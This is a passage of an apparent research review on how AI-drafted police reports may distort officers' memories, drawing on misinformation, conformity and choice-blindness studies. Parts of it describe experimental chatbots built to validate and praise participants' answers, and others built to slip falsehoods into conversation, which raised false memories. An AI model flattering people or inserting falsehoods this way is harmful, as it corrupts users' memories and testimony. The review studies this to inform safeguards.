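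The researchers tested two safeguards: checking the report for mistakes, which they called active error monitoring, and watching body-camera footage of the incident. The article calls both "largely effective" at reducing the damage. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference abstract by the same team (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), calls the protection "partial". The descriptions could both be accurate if the safeguards removed most of the effect but not all of it. However, a police department that reads "largely effective" may see less reason to add to the officer's review than one that reads "partial".

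The success of error monitoring is the best experimental support so far for the idea that a signer's review can work. It suggests that people who read to find mistakes are better protected from them than people who just read. A department could ask officers to read this way at little cost, but it can't ensure that an officer with five reports to finish will read each one the way a study participant does when told to look for errors.

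Footage shows the reader the event again, rather than just giving a reason for suspicion. But it can correct only the details it shows. The camera at the night stop recorded a dark jacket, so watching the video would not correct the sentence about the waistband. People can also misremember footage. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) tested how false information from an officer affects memory for body-camera video. According to Discover magazine's account of the work, falsified police reports could lead viewers to remember things that were not there.

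The largest limitation of the 2026 experiment is that its participants read about the incident instead of witnessing it, so the researchers tested whether a second text can distort the memory of a first. Two texts are probably easier to confuse than a text and an experience, because a memory of reading contains no voices, smells or movement. This would make real officers more resistant than the participants. On the other hand, the participants first read a clear, accurate and complete account in calm conditions. An officer may see only a minute of a confusing incident in the dark, which could make the officer's memory easier to distort.

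### Does it matter that a machine wrote it?

Knowing that AI produced a text may not lead people to discount it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people. The researchers used ChatGPT to produce a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human author named Alex Kennedy. The article influenced readers' reasoning about equally under both names.

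Adding ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no effect. A longer explanation of why AI systems produce errors lowered people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the article. A specific correction of the article's claims worked better, but only the correction and the explanation together removed the article's influence entirely.

The experiments measured opinions about economics, not memory for an event, so they are only indirect evidence about signers. But they show that people can distrust AI in general and still accept the claims in an AI-written text. An officer could sincerely agree that language models make mistakes, acknowledge in the signed statement that Draft One was used, and still believe the sentence about the waistband. General training on the weaknesses of AI may help less than telling the officer which sentences in a draft the recording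 doesn't support.

Memory experiments with chatbots show how much a system's design matters. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered on a written survey, another answered to a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot running on a large language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them.

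| Before the memory test | False details accepted, same day | False details accepted, one week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People questioned by the language-model chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as people who were not questioned, and were about twice as confident in them. A week later, the number had not fallen, but the group that was not questioned was making more errors, so the gap between the groups had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16.

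This early result is limited evidence about AI drafts. The chatbot told people who accepted a false detail that they were correct and praised their attention, and most of the extra harm probably came from that. Draft One gives no praise to an officer who leaves an error in a draft, only a document that states the error as fact. The written survey doubled the error rate without any encouragement, so it is a better guide to what a plain draft might do.

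PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes a later study, in which some of the same researchers tested a subtler method with 180 people. Their chatbots slipped small falsehoods into a conversation, which also increased false memories. This method is closer to an AI draft, where errors sit among many accurate statements, although the chatbots, unlike a drafting tool, were designed to mislead.

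A chatbot that supplies no details can also help a witness remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), some witnesses gave a brief account to a person or a chatbot soon after the event. In a full interview a week later, those who had talked to the chatbot recalled 47% more correct information than witnesses who had given no early account, and those who had talked to a person recalled 37% more. Neither group made more errors. Recalling an event early therefore seems to preserve the memory, but it may not protect the memory from a wrong account read later. Contrary to earlier findings, the fifty-year meta-analysis found no significant difference in the misinformation effect between people who had taken a memory test after the event and people who had not.

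### What signers do that participants did not

The basic finding should apply to signers, since it has held for slides, films, recordings and texts, and for soldiers as well as students. When an officer reads a draft hours after the event and it contains a plausible mistake about a detail they barely noticed, they will sometimes report the mistake as a memory. The rate is much less certain, because signing an AI draft differs from these experiments in ways that could raise or lower it.

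Experimenters usually choose their errors arbitrarily, swapping skis for a shovel. When a language model errs, it tends to write what would plausibly have happened, given the words on the recording. These errors should be harder to notice because they also fit the officer's expectations. They are probably also rarer. Szpitalak and Polczyk put ten errors into one short summary, whereas an officer might read several drafts without finding a serious error. Fewer errors do less harm overall, but an officer who seldom finds one has less reason to keep looking.

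Participants in these experiments read the wrong account, and some searched it for errors, but they did not edit it into a document of their own. Editing might protect memory if it makes the officer think back to the event, much as error monitoring did for Spearing's participants. But the INSERT prompts direct the officer's attention to what is missing from the draft and away from the claims already in it. Signing could strengthen the draft's effect on memory by publicly committing the officer to the text. The officer may also examine the draft less critically because it is written in the first person ("I saw"), whereas participants read a stranger's description.

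An experiment could settle much of this. Officers would go through a staged stop while hidden cameras recorded what the body camera missed, and then edit and sign an AI draft containing known errors. Some would write their own account before seeing the draft. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone that the draft contained mistakes and pay them for each one they could correct from memory. Errors that officers could now correct would mostly be cases where they had deferred to the draft. Errors that officers had avoided in their first account but now insisted on would be cases where the draft had changed their memory. No published experiment has yet done this with officers, so departments that rely on the signature do not know whether officers who sign a wrong draft are deferring to it or misremembering the event.

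## How one witness's account spreads to another

Psychologists have had more success separating deference from contamination among witnesses who talk to each other. When two people compare what they saw, one's report often comes to match the other's, including its mistakes. Psychologists call this memory conformity.

*When Eyewitnesses Talk* (Wright, Memon and colleagues, 2009) describes an example from the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the attack. At first only the most confident of them said that McVeigh had an accomplice with him. After the three had talked, the other two remembered an accomplice as well, so all three reports of him came from one witness. The FBI now thinks this man was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

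### Two films of the same crime

Real cases can't show how often one witness's account spreads to another, because nobody knows exactly what each witness saw. For *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan controlled this by showing the two members of each pair different films of the same staged crime. The films were shot from different angles, so each contained details missing from the other, but the participants believed they had watched the same film. Some pairs then discussed it, others did not, and everyone took a recall test alone. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% reported at least one of two details that only their partner had seen. People aged 60 to 80 were as susceptible as people aged 18 to 30.

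The 71% is the share of witnesses who picked up at least one detail, not the share of details picked up. If each witness had an independent 46% chance of picking up each detail, about 71% would pick up at least one. The details did appear in the partner's film, but the witnesses wrongly reported seeing them themselves.

### Politeness, trust and memory

Wright and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a witness might repeat a detail from someone else. The witness may not want to disagree (normative influence), may think the other person knows better (informational influence), or may come to remember the detail as part of the event.

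An experiment from 1996 separates the first two by changing what is at stake. Participants had to pick a culprit after hearing a wrong answer from someone secretly working for the researchers. When the task was easy, most of them must have known the answer was wrong, but some still went along with it. According to *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (2024), twice as many did so when they thought the results were only pilot data as when they thought police and courts would use them and the most accurate participants would win money. When the task was hard, people went along more often if they thought the answer mattered. The threat of punishment for a false report could therefore make officers better at catching a draft's errors in details they remember well, but worse at catching its other errors.

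Trust explains more memory conformity than politeness does. People conform heavily even when they answer in secret, so politeness can't explain most of it. In a 2007 experiment, researchers showed pictures to pairs of people and told participants that they had looked at a scene for either half or twice as long as their partner had. Those who thought they had looked for less time were more likely to believe their partner.

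To find out whether memory changes too, the same researchers had witnesses discuss an event, write individual accounts, and circle anything they remembered only from their partner. The witnesses circled about half of the wrong details and attributed the rest to the event. People who have to choose a source may name the event without remembering the detail from it. But when another team also let people answer "both" or "neither", people still said most of the time that a suggested item had been in the original scene.

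Normative and informational influence are both forms of deference. Normative influence should disappear when a lawyer questions the officer alone. Informational influence is harder to expose, because an officer who believes the draft will repeat its version in private. A lawyer would have to ask what the officer can picture as well as what happened. The third route is contamination, and informational influence can lead to it. Wright and colleagues note that someone who believes a detail and thinks about the event may construct a memory of that detail.

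### When police officers confer

In *Postincident conferring by law enforcement officers* (2013), Hope, Gabbert and Fraser put 300 armed officers through a staged crime and let some of them confer while writing their statements. Conferring made no overall difference to accuracy, but it made the officers more confident. Almost half of the errors an officer mentioned in discussion reappeared in at least one teammate's statement. Average accuracy can hide this spread of errors, presumably because most of what colleagues tell each other is correct. A department that compared only the average accuracy of reports written with and without AI drafts could miss the same problem.

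Some officers in the experiment wrote their own statements before conferring. Afterwards, 59% of them changed their statements, but none adopted a colleague's error.

Talking can also remove mistakes, because one witness may question the other's errors. *Recounting a Common Experience* (2018) describes research in which witnesses interviewed together gave more accurate testimony. Police officers may not get this benefit. Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and van Koppen tested 86 Dutch officers in *Writing Alone or Together* (2018). Working in pairs, the officers dealt with a police trainer playing a suspicious man in a parked car, while two cameras recorded what happened. Some pairs then wrote a joint report, and in other pairs each officer wrote separately.

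The joint reports contained 28% fewer details than the two separate reports combined, and the clearest losses were in details about what the officers and the suspect did. The joint reports were also no more accurate. In them, 7.1% of details were wrong, compared with 6.1% in the separate reports, a difference that could easily be chance. Vredeveldt and colleagues suggest that police culture discourages officers from contradicting each other. When pairs wrote separate reports first and a joint one afterwards, only 3.9% of the details in the joint report were wrong. Some of that improvement may have come from recalling the event a second time, which the researchers could not rule out with this design.

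Dutch officers often submit one report with two signatures, so the researchers asked police officials how pairs write these reports, and whether one officer drafts a version that the other revises or just signs. That would be the closest human equivalent of editing an AI draft, but the officials could say only that it depends on the officers.

### Why some forces keep officers apart

In 2008, police in London shot dead Mark Saunders, a barrister who had been firing a shotgun from his window. Heaton-Armstrong and Wolchover write in *Conferring the crossroads* that the officers conferred while recording their accounts, as police guidance then allowed. A legal challenge argued that the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC), which was investigating the death, had violated the right to life by permitting this.

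The IPCC later proposed separating officers after deaths and serious injuries until they had given their own accounts. In draft guidance quoted by The Justice Gap, it warned that conferring could "undermine the integrity of their evidence" and damage public confidence. The proposal met a backlash, although the IPCC insisted that it treated officers as witnesses, not suspects. It also accepted that separation must wait until lives are no longer at risk. Its successor, the IOPC, kept the principle in 2018 by requiring forces to take "concrete measures" against conferring. The home secretary approved the revised rules, according to Wolchover and Heaton-Armstrong's *Casting police as criminals?* (2019).

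Public confidence can suffer even if nobody's memory changes. Hope and Gabbert's *Memory at the Sharp End* cites the inquiry into the death of Robert Dziekanski, who died in Vancouver in 2007 after officers used a Taser on him. The inquiry found that the officers' discussions had led to "surprisingly similar accounts". When accounts are that similar, a reader can't tell whether the similarity comes from the event or from the conversation.

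AI drafts could produce the same similarity between the accounts of officers who never confer. Two cameras at one scene record many of the same voices, and the same model may write both drafts. One officer's mistaken remark can also reach the other's draft through the microphone, the way a colleague's remark about the colour of the car ended up in Sergeant Gilmore's draft. A force that separates its officers after a shooting would also have to withhold these drafts, because officers could otherwise pick up each other's accounts by reading them.

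### Is an AI draft like a second witness?

Milne and May, who study investigative interviewing, discussed contamination by other witnesses and by AI together in The Conversation in 2026. They reported that AI systems which validate and elaborate on people's accounts can reduce the accuracy of recall. A drafting tool doesn't flatter the officer, however, so a comparison between the tool and another witness has to be based on the tool's actual behavior.

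An AI draft states things confidently, and witnesses trust a partner who seems surer than they are. The draft also comes before the witness's own account. Hope and Gabbert report that the witness who raises a detail first usually has more influence, even when the other disputes it. This is partly because people who think their memory is better tend to speak first, so the police experiments are better evidence that order matters. In those experiments, writing their own account before hearing a colleague's protected officers from its influence. An officer who opens an AI draft before writing their own account loses that protection.

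People can conform to another person's account even when that person is not in the room. Carnero-Sierra and Menor, in *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect* (2021), gave 40 people written cards with a fictional participant's answers. False items from the cards appeared in their later recall, especially items typical of the scene. A language model's mistakes are also likely to be typical of the scene, since it fills gaps with what usually happens.

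An AI's answers can also influence what people report remembering. In *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (2021), Allan, Oren and colleagues showed 296 people household scenes, then asked about details while displaying an answer attributed to either a human partner or an AI. Across three experiments, people followed the two sources to a similar extent. In the first experiment, people rated their own memory as less reliable when the partner was an AI, although both partners were right only half the time. That difference faded when each answer came with a stated likelihood of being correct. When the stated likelihoods were accurate, people who had seen a scene only briefly relied more on the likelier answers and no more on the doubtful ones. An AI draft in uniform prose doesn't show officers which details are more likely to be correct.

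Allan and colleagues measured conformity only while the answer was on the screen, so they could not distinguish deference from contamination. Lazzaro, Weidinger and colleagues come closer to doing so in *Social Conformity in Autism* (2018). Their 44 participants, half of them autistic, studied a list of words and then said which words they recognised. In a second test, before answering some of the questions, they saw unanimous wrong answers, supposedly from four other participants or four computer programs. Before a third test, the researchers told them that those answers had been random. Autistic and non-autistic people conformed at similar rates. The figures below are for the 22 non-autistic participants, on questions they had originally answered correctly.

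| Answers shown in the second test | Wrong in the second test | Wrong in both the second and third tests |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, all wrong | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| None (same block of questions) | 23.6% | 12.3% |
| Four computer programs, all wrong | 44.7% | 19.2% |
| None (same block of questions) | 23.6% | 13.6% |

Beyond ordinary forgetting, the human answers added about 35 percentage points of error, of which 15 persisted. The computers' answers added 21 points, of which about 6 persisted, and those 6 could be due to chance. On this evidence, people mostly defer to a machine and recover their own answer once they learn that it was unreliable.

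I would not expect officers to recover as easily.

The third test came less than an hour after the second, and nobody edited or signed the wrong answers in between. The researchers had also told participants that the programs searched a database of words for the answer most likely to be correct. Allan and colleagues' AI had supposedly viewed the scenes, which is closer to software that works from a recording. People followed it about as much as they followed a person. Machines can leave lasting errors too. Chan and colleagues found false memories a week after a chatbot interview.

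Lazzaro's participants all answered from memory before seeing anyone else's answers, and many still changed their minds. Unlike the officers who wrote their own statements before conferring, they had no written account to look back at. Recalling an event first may protect a witness less than having a written account of it.

Other findings about witnesses depend on a human partner. People conform more to friends and romantic partners than to strangers, and more to someone they talk to than to someone whose account they get secondhand. Officers might correct an AI draft more freely than they correct a colleague, who may take offence. But this would help only with mistakes they notice, and they would lose the chance for a colleague to ask whether they are sure.

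The recording behind the draft complicates the comparison because it is a good reason to trust the draft about what people said but not about what they did. The officer could ask a colleague, "Could you see his hand from where you were?" and learn that the colleague was guessing. The draft's sentence about the waistband comes with no such answer, and the accurate quotations around it make it seem more credible.

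Unlike a second witness's account, an AI draft is also written as if the officer were speaking. Remembering a colleague's voice or face, or the place where they talked, helps the officer recall where a detail came from. Even with those clues, witnesses in the 2007 experiment attributed about half of their borrowed details to the event. A draft that reads "I saw the man reach into his waistband" offers fewer clues, because it has the form of the officer's own reports and the officer has reworked parts of it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues found a related confusion in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025). A week after producing ideas and texts with and without AI, 184 people had trouble remembering which were which, most of all when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. Nobody has tested whether a first-person draft turns this confusion about who wrote something into confusion about who saw it.

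The findings about trust therefore apply best to AI drafts. Officers will probably follow a draft most where their memory is weak and the draft's version is plausible, and less if they have their own written account beside them. They face little pressure to agree with a colleague, but there is also little chance that a colleague will catch a mistake. It is unclear whether a draft changes memory as much as a conversation does. In Lazzaro's study, computers had less lasting influence than people, but they did not write in the participant's own voice.

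## Whether people notice errors in statements presented as their own

Psychologists have also tested false accounts written in the witness's own voice. They secretly change parts of a witness's statement, hand it back as the witness's own words and count how many of the changes the witness notices.

### Choice blindness

The method comes from experiments on preferences. In 2005, Petter Johansson and his co-authors showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Using a card trick, the experimenter sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People objected to only 13% of these swaps. Some praised earrings that only the rejected face wore.

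Choice blindness is the failure to notice that what you are given is not what you chose. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes a jam tasting in which two-thirds of shoppers missed a switch to the flavour they had rejected. Choice blindness also occurs when people unknowingly defend the opposite of a political opinion they gave minutes earlier.

People who rate faces or jam may not care much about their answers, whereas a witness to a crime has an event to remember and more reason to describe it accurately.

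### Witnesses who reread their own statements

The experiments closest to an officer's review are the three in *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017). They had 29, 40 and 32 participants, nearly all students. Everyone watched a film, less than three minutes long, in which a man at a bus stop asks a woman out, then grabs and pushes her when she refuses. Participants then typed an account of it, saved the file and printed it.

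An experimenter then opened the file from another computer and changed up to four details that the witness had reported. In the altered versions, the heavily built victim had a normal figure, or the attacker pushed her to the ground instead of into the bus stop. The witnesses reread the statement on screen and on paper within 30 minutes, after 48 hours or after a month, depending on the experiment. An interviewer asked them about ten details, including the altered ones.

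The researchers counted an alteration as noticed at the time if the witness raised even a mild doubt about it while reading or answering. Afterwards, they told the witnesses in a questionnaire that some people's statements had been altered, and asked whether theirs was one of them and which details had changed. If a witness answered correctly, the researchers counted the alteration as noticed afterwards.

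| Delay before rereading | Details altered | Noticed at the time | Noticed at the time or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 82 | 74.4% | 89.0% |
| 48 hours | 108 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| One month | 78 | 37.2% | 53.8% |

The article's abstract gives the range for one month as 36–52%, but its counts, 29 and 42 out of 78, work out to the slightly higher figures in the table.

The third column is the most relevant to signing a statement. Witnesses made the additional detections after they had let the statement stand and after a questionnaire had suggested that someone might have tampered with it. Officers do not get such a questionnaire after signing a report.

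Even so, the results at the two shorter delays support the officer's review. Witnesses noticed three in four alterations without being warned to look for them. Across the three experiments, they identified 210 altered details and wrongly suspected only 23 unaltered ones. If we ignore those false alarms, the likelihood ratio of an endorsement is about 4 at the shorter delays, so an endorsement would be useful evidence. After a month the ratio is about 1.6, the same as for a signer in the earlier model who defers to the draft on half of all details.

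But the procedure made the alterations easier to notice than errors in a police report would be. The interviewer asked about every altered detail, whereas an officer has to find a draft's errors without help. The researchers also altered only details that the witness had reported, and at least 97% of those reports were correct, so nearly everyone had known the right answer. Officers, by contrast, also have to sign sentences about things they barely noticed.

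Whether witnesses noticed an error also depended on the kind of detail altered. They challenged the false push to the ground 88% of the time within 30 minutes and 52% of the time after a month. They did worst with an alteration that had two bystanders walking away with their bicycles instead of riding them, which only 10% noticed. Like the waistband error, it changes one small part of a movement and nothing else in the scene.

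The researchers used the bicycle alteration only in the one-month experiment, and it may have been hard to notice at any delay. Without it, the one-month rates would be about 47% and 69%. On the three details altered in every experiment, witnesses still did significantly worse after a month. The samples were small and people were not assigned to the delays at random, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the drop is large enough to suggest that an officer who rereads a report shortly before a trial is much less likely to find its errors than one who reads it on the night.

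Sagana and colleagues review two earlier studies that used spoken statements. In one, Christianson, Engelberg and Gustafson (2007) questioned people about a mock crime, made six changes while transcribing their answers, and told them to look for mistakes in the transcript. Witnesses who read the transcript aloud found 71.6% of the changes, but those who listened to the experimenter read it found only 15%. On this evidence, officers who approved a draft by listening to it would miss most of its errors.

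Van Bergen and colleagues (2010) reported detection rates of 55% after a day and 27.5% after two weeks. Their witnesses accepted new details as well as changes to what they had said. The new details are the closest parallel to a language model filling a gap with something nobody mentioned. People who distrusted their own memory were more likely to accept false details.

Witnesses who typed their own statements did better than van Bergen's witnesses, even after a longer delay. Sagana and colleagues suggest this is because writing is slow, lets people monitor what they are reporting, and leaves them with stronger cues for remembering it later. The studies differed in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

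### What an unnoticed change does to memory

Other experiments examined what witnesses who had missed an alteration later said about the event. *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes the first of these experiments, which Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus published with a second in *Memory Blindness* (2016).

In the first experiment, 180 students watched slides in which someone steals a woman's wallet. They then answered ten questions about details such as the thief's height, each on a 15-point scale. After a break they saw their answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them by four points. A student who had put the thief's height at five feet ten might now see an answer of six feet. After another break, they answered the same questions again.

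On average, students' answers to the altered questions moved about one point toward the false version. Of the changes students made to these answers, 81.5% were in that direction. Their other answers showed no such drift. It is unclear how many students noticed the alterations. Only 4% mentioned anything related to them when asked if the study had seemed odd. On a much broader measure, which counted everyone who found anything odd or guessed the study's purpose from four options, the figure was 36%.

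Cochran told half of the students that the answers had come from another participant. On one of two measures, this distorted memory more than presenting the answers as the students' own. Students were probably quicker to suspect a mistake when an answer presented as their own differed from the one they had given, because another participant could simply have disagreed with them. Presenting a wrong account as the witness's own may therefore do less harm than it seems, if the witness really did give an earlier account.

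The second experiment used a lineup. People watched slides of a man stealing a car stereo and picked him out of six photographs. They were then shown a different face as their choice and had to explain why they had picked it. According to Cochran and colleagues, over half did not notice the swap. When they later saw the lineup again, 54% of those who had not noticed changed their choice, compared with 13% of those who had noticed.

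In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) also found that 57% of the changed choices went to the face the experimenters had substituted. So about three in ten of the people who missed the swap later identified that face as the thief's. People with weak memories of the thief were probably more likely both to miss the swap and to change their minds anyway, so the swap may not account for the whole difference. Cochran and colleagues named the effect memory blindness, meaning that witnesses fail to notice a change to their own report and later remember the event in line with it.

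Stille and colleagues tested this with 54 people, who watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it. While they were still in the room, an experimenter used hidden stickers to alter three of their answers. In a discussion minutes later, the participants corrected 61% of the alterations. They mostly blamed themselves, saying they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line, and only eight suspected tampering. An officer could likewise correct a mistake in a draft without suspecting the software.

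Missed alterations strongly affected people's later answers. On a final questionnaire, 68% of these altered answers had shifted toward the false version, whereas only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. Even when people corrected an alteration, they often didn't return to their original answer. Of the corrected marks, 64% were closer to the false version than the original marks had been, although a mark that began near the end of the line had little room to move the other way. An officer might similarly change "reached into his waistband" to "put his hand on his waistband", which is closer to what happened but still wrong.

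To be consistent, people may repeat an answer they think they have already given, so these shifts do not prove that their memories had changed. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then showed them three false ratings as their own. People missed nearly 41% of these. But when the researchers revealed that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, people gave the false rating in only 3% of trials.

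Those people had mostly deferred to a rating they thought was their own, and that rating had not replaced the real one in their memory. But a rating of a face is much simpler than a memory of a crime, and the delay was short.

### Warnings and silent doubts

A department could warn officers that drafts contain errors, in the hope that they catch more of them. Warnings reduce the harm done by other people's misleading accounts, but they seem to work less well when people believe the account is their own. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach asked 119 students to pick the perpetrators of four filmed crimes from photo lineups. Two days later, the students had to explain their choices as if to a judge, but two of the four faces they were shown were not the ones they had picked.

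One group of students first read a warning that procedural errors can occur in identifications. Two groups read a warning only after explaining their choices, and a fourth received none. Across the four groups, students noticed 18.9% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to 60.9% by the end of the final questionnaire, which suggested that some choices had been swapped.

The early warning did not raise this total, but it seemed to make students object sooner. Students who had read it objected on the spot more often than the two groups warned later, but not significantly more often than the group that was never warned. None of these three comparison groups had read a warning at that stage, so the evidence that warnings speed up detection is weaker than the article's title implies. If the effect is real, it would help with police reports, because an objection is most useful before the officer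 signs.

The students noticed more often when their rejection of a lineup had been changed to an identification than when one face had been swapped for another. In an earlier field study by the same team, people missed 12–18% of the first kind of change and 71–82% of the second. Officers should likewise find it easier to notice that a draft reports a search that never happened than that it misplaces a hand by a few inches.

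Many students had doubts that they did not mention. After students saw a swapped face, their average confidence in their choice fell from 69% to 44%, compared with a fall from 71% to 66% for faces that had not been swapped. Too few students objected on the spot to account for a drop that large. An officer's signature on a statement does not show whether the officer has doubts like these.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people described as blind to a swap noticed it. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between pairs of photographs or faces on a screen while the researchers measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported it. Afterwards, participants could also identify swaps they had not mentioned at the time. The pupil evidence is limited for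 swaps that people never reported, even afterwards, because only 11 people in the first experiment had any such trials. A widened pupil also doesn't prove that someone consciously knew what was wrong. But the findings make it hard to treat a failure to report a swap as evidence that the person didn't notice it.

Wu (2026) argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that people who notice a mistake and say nothing leave the same record as people who miss it, so the difference does not matter to anyone who only uses the record. This is true for a judge reading a signed report, but not for a defence lawyer who can question the officer.

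### Officers who have nothing to compare

Witnesses who reread their own statements can notice an alteration by remembering either the event or what they wrote about it. A student who typed that the victim was heavily built may recall choosing those words even if their memory of her appearance has faded. An officer who opens an AI draft before writing anything can rely only on memory of the event, and these experiments do not show how many alterations people would have noticed from that alone. The 75% detection rate is therefore evidence for letting officers check a report against an account they have already given, but it may be far too high for officers who have not given one.

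Officers do have some advantages over the students. They know that software wrote the draft and that their job is to check it, while the students had no reason to doubt a file they had typed themselves. Officers also took part in the event instead of watching it on a screen, and most of them read the draft within hours.

People can be very bad at noticing errors in text they did not write. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, a task that AI companies use to train language models on human preferences. On some trials, Wu presented the rejected answer as their choice on the next page and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. They had no event to remember and little reason to care which answer they had picked, so officers should do much better. But the gap between 9% and 75% is consistent with the idea that composing a text helps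 people recognise changes to it.

An earlier account may not help if the person prefers the AI's version. The closest test of this, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), used opinions instead of witnessed events. The researchers had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the researchers asked the writers to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

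The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. Yet readers thought the AI-assisted paragraphs expressed more extreme and more confident opinions, and most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, explicit warnings about these distortions did not change how often people edited or which version they preferred.

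An opinion can shift slightly without becoming false, and the writers faced no consequences for leaving a poor paragraph unchanged. Officers have to get facts right and have more to lose if they don't. No experiment has yet tested whether witnesses notice errors in an AI draft written as their own account, with or without an earlier account to compare it with.

Cochran and colleagues describe a criminal case that shows what can happen when a witness cannot remember giving an account. In 2003, someone shot Sheryl Hilde and her husband at a campsite in Oregon, killing him. At first she said both that the gunman was a man she had met there earlier, Samuel Lawson, and that she had not seen the gunman's face. Two days later, in hospital, medicated and unable to speak, she could not pick Lawson out of a photo lineup. The police then asked her suggestive questions until she identified the man from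 the campsite.

Weeks later, Hilde had no memory of that interview. She then reviewed the answers she had given in it and came to believe that Lawson was the gunman. Nobody can establish how much the review changed her memory, but by the trial she had no doubts and testified that she "always knew it was him". Lawson was convicted in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014.

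## How a draft steers the person who edits it

An AI draft can put an error into a signed report without contaminating anyone's memory. The officer may correctly remember that the man's hand stopped short of his waistband and still sign a sentence that puts it inside. Anchoring or automation bias can cause this.

Anchoring means that a final judgment or text stays too close to the starting point someone supplied. An anchored officer thinks back to the stop and changes the draft, but not enough. For example, the corrected sentence may still put the man's hand on his waistband. The starting point can come from anywhere, including a colleague's notes or a form with standard phrases filled in.

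Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. An officer with this bias may not try to remember what happened, because the software has usually been right. In the earlier model, such an officer defers on more details. Anchoring fits that model less well, because an officer who half-corrects a sentence neither endorses it nor fully objects to it. Someone who compares the draft with the signed report may even take the partial correction as a sign that the officer checked the sentence carefully.

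### Judging sentences instead of recalling events

An officer who writes a report from scratch has to keep recalling what happened next, but editing a draft can take less effort because the officer can just check whether each sentence looks right, perhaps without thinking about the event.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference in people writing short opinion pieces about social media. An AI assistant suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about two seconds. Right afterwards, 19 writers watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. Several said they had been working out what to say when a suggestion appeared, and had then switched to judging it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said.

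In the standard account of writing, people search their memory for ideas, put them into words and evaluate the result. Writers using the assistant started by evaluating its suggestions, and many kept a suggestion only because it did not contradict anything they meant to say. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". When writers edited a suggestion, they often changed the style or the strength of the claim and kept the main idea. They still felt in control because they could have deleted any suggestion.

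A police report should meet a higher standard than the officer finding nothing wrong with it. If a draft says that someone reached for their waistband, an officer who remembers a hand near the waistband and a warning about reaching may see nothing to object to. To write that sentence unaided, the officer would first have had to picture the movement.

An earlier experiment gives some idea of how strong the effect is. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant that argued for one side (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Those people were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). Their answers to a later survey also shifted toward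 the assistant's view.

Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of these sessions. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent so long reading suggestions. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the finished text were about four times higher, and the odds that the writer covered it in their own words were 65% higher. Part of this link would exist even if suggestions had no influence, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had started. But people randomly assigned the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, which their own starting topics cannot explain.

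Draft One supplies far more than these assistants did, because the officer can receive the whole narrative before writing a sentence. The transcript largely determines the order of events and how much space each one gets. A two-minute argument about a name might fill a paragraph, while a silent half-second movement gets one sentence or none. The officer can change the order and the proportions, but has little reason to if nothing in the draft seems false.

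### Whether a warning helps

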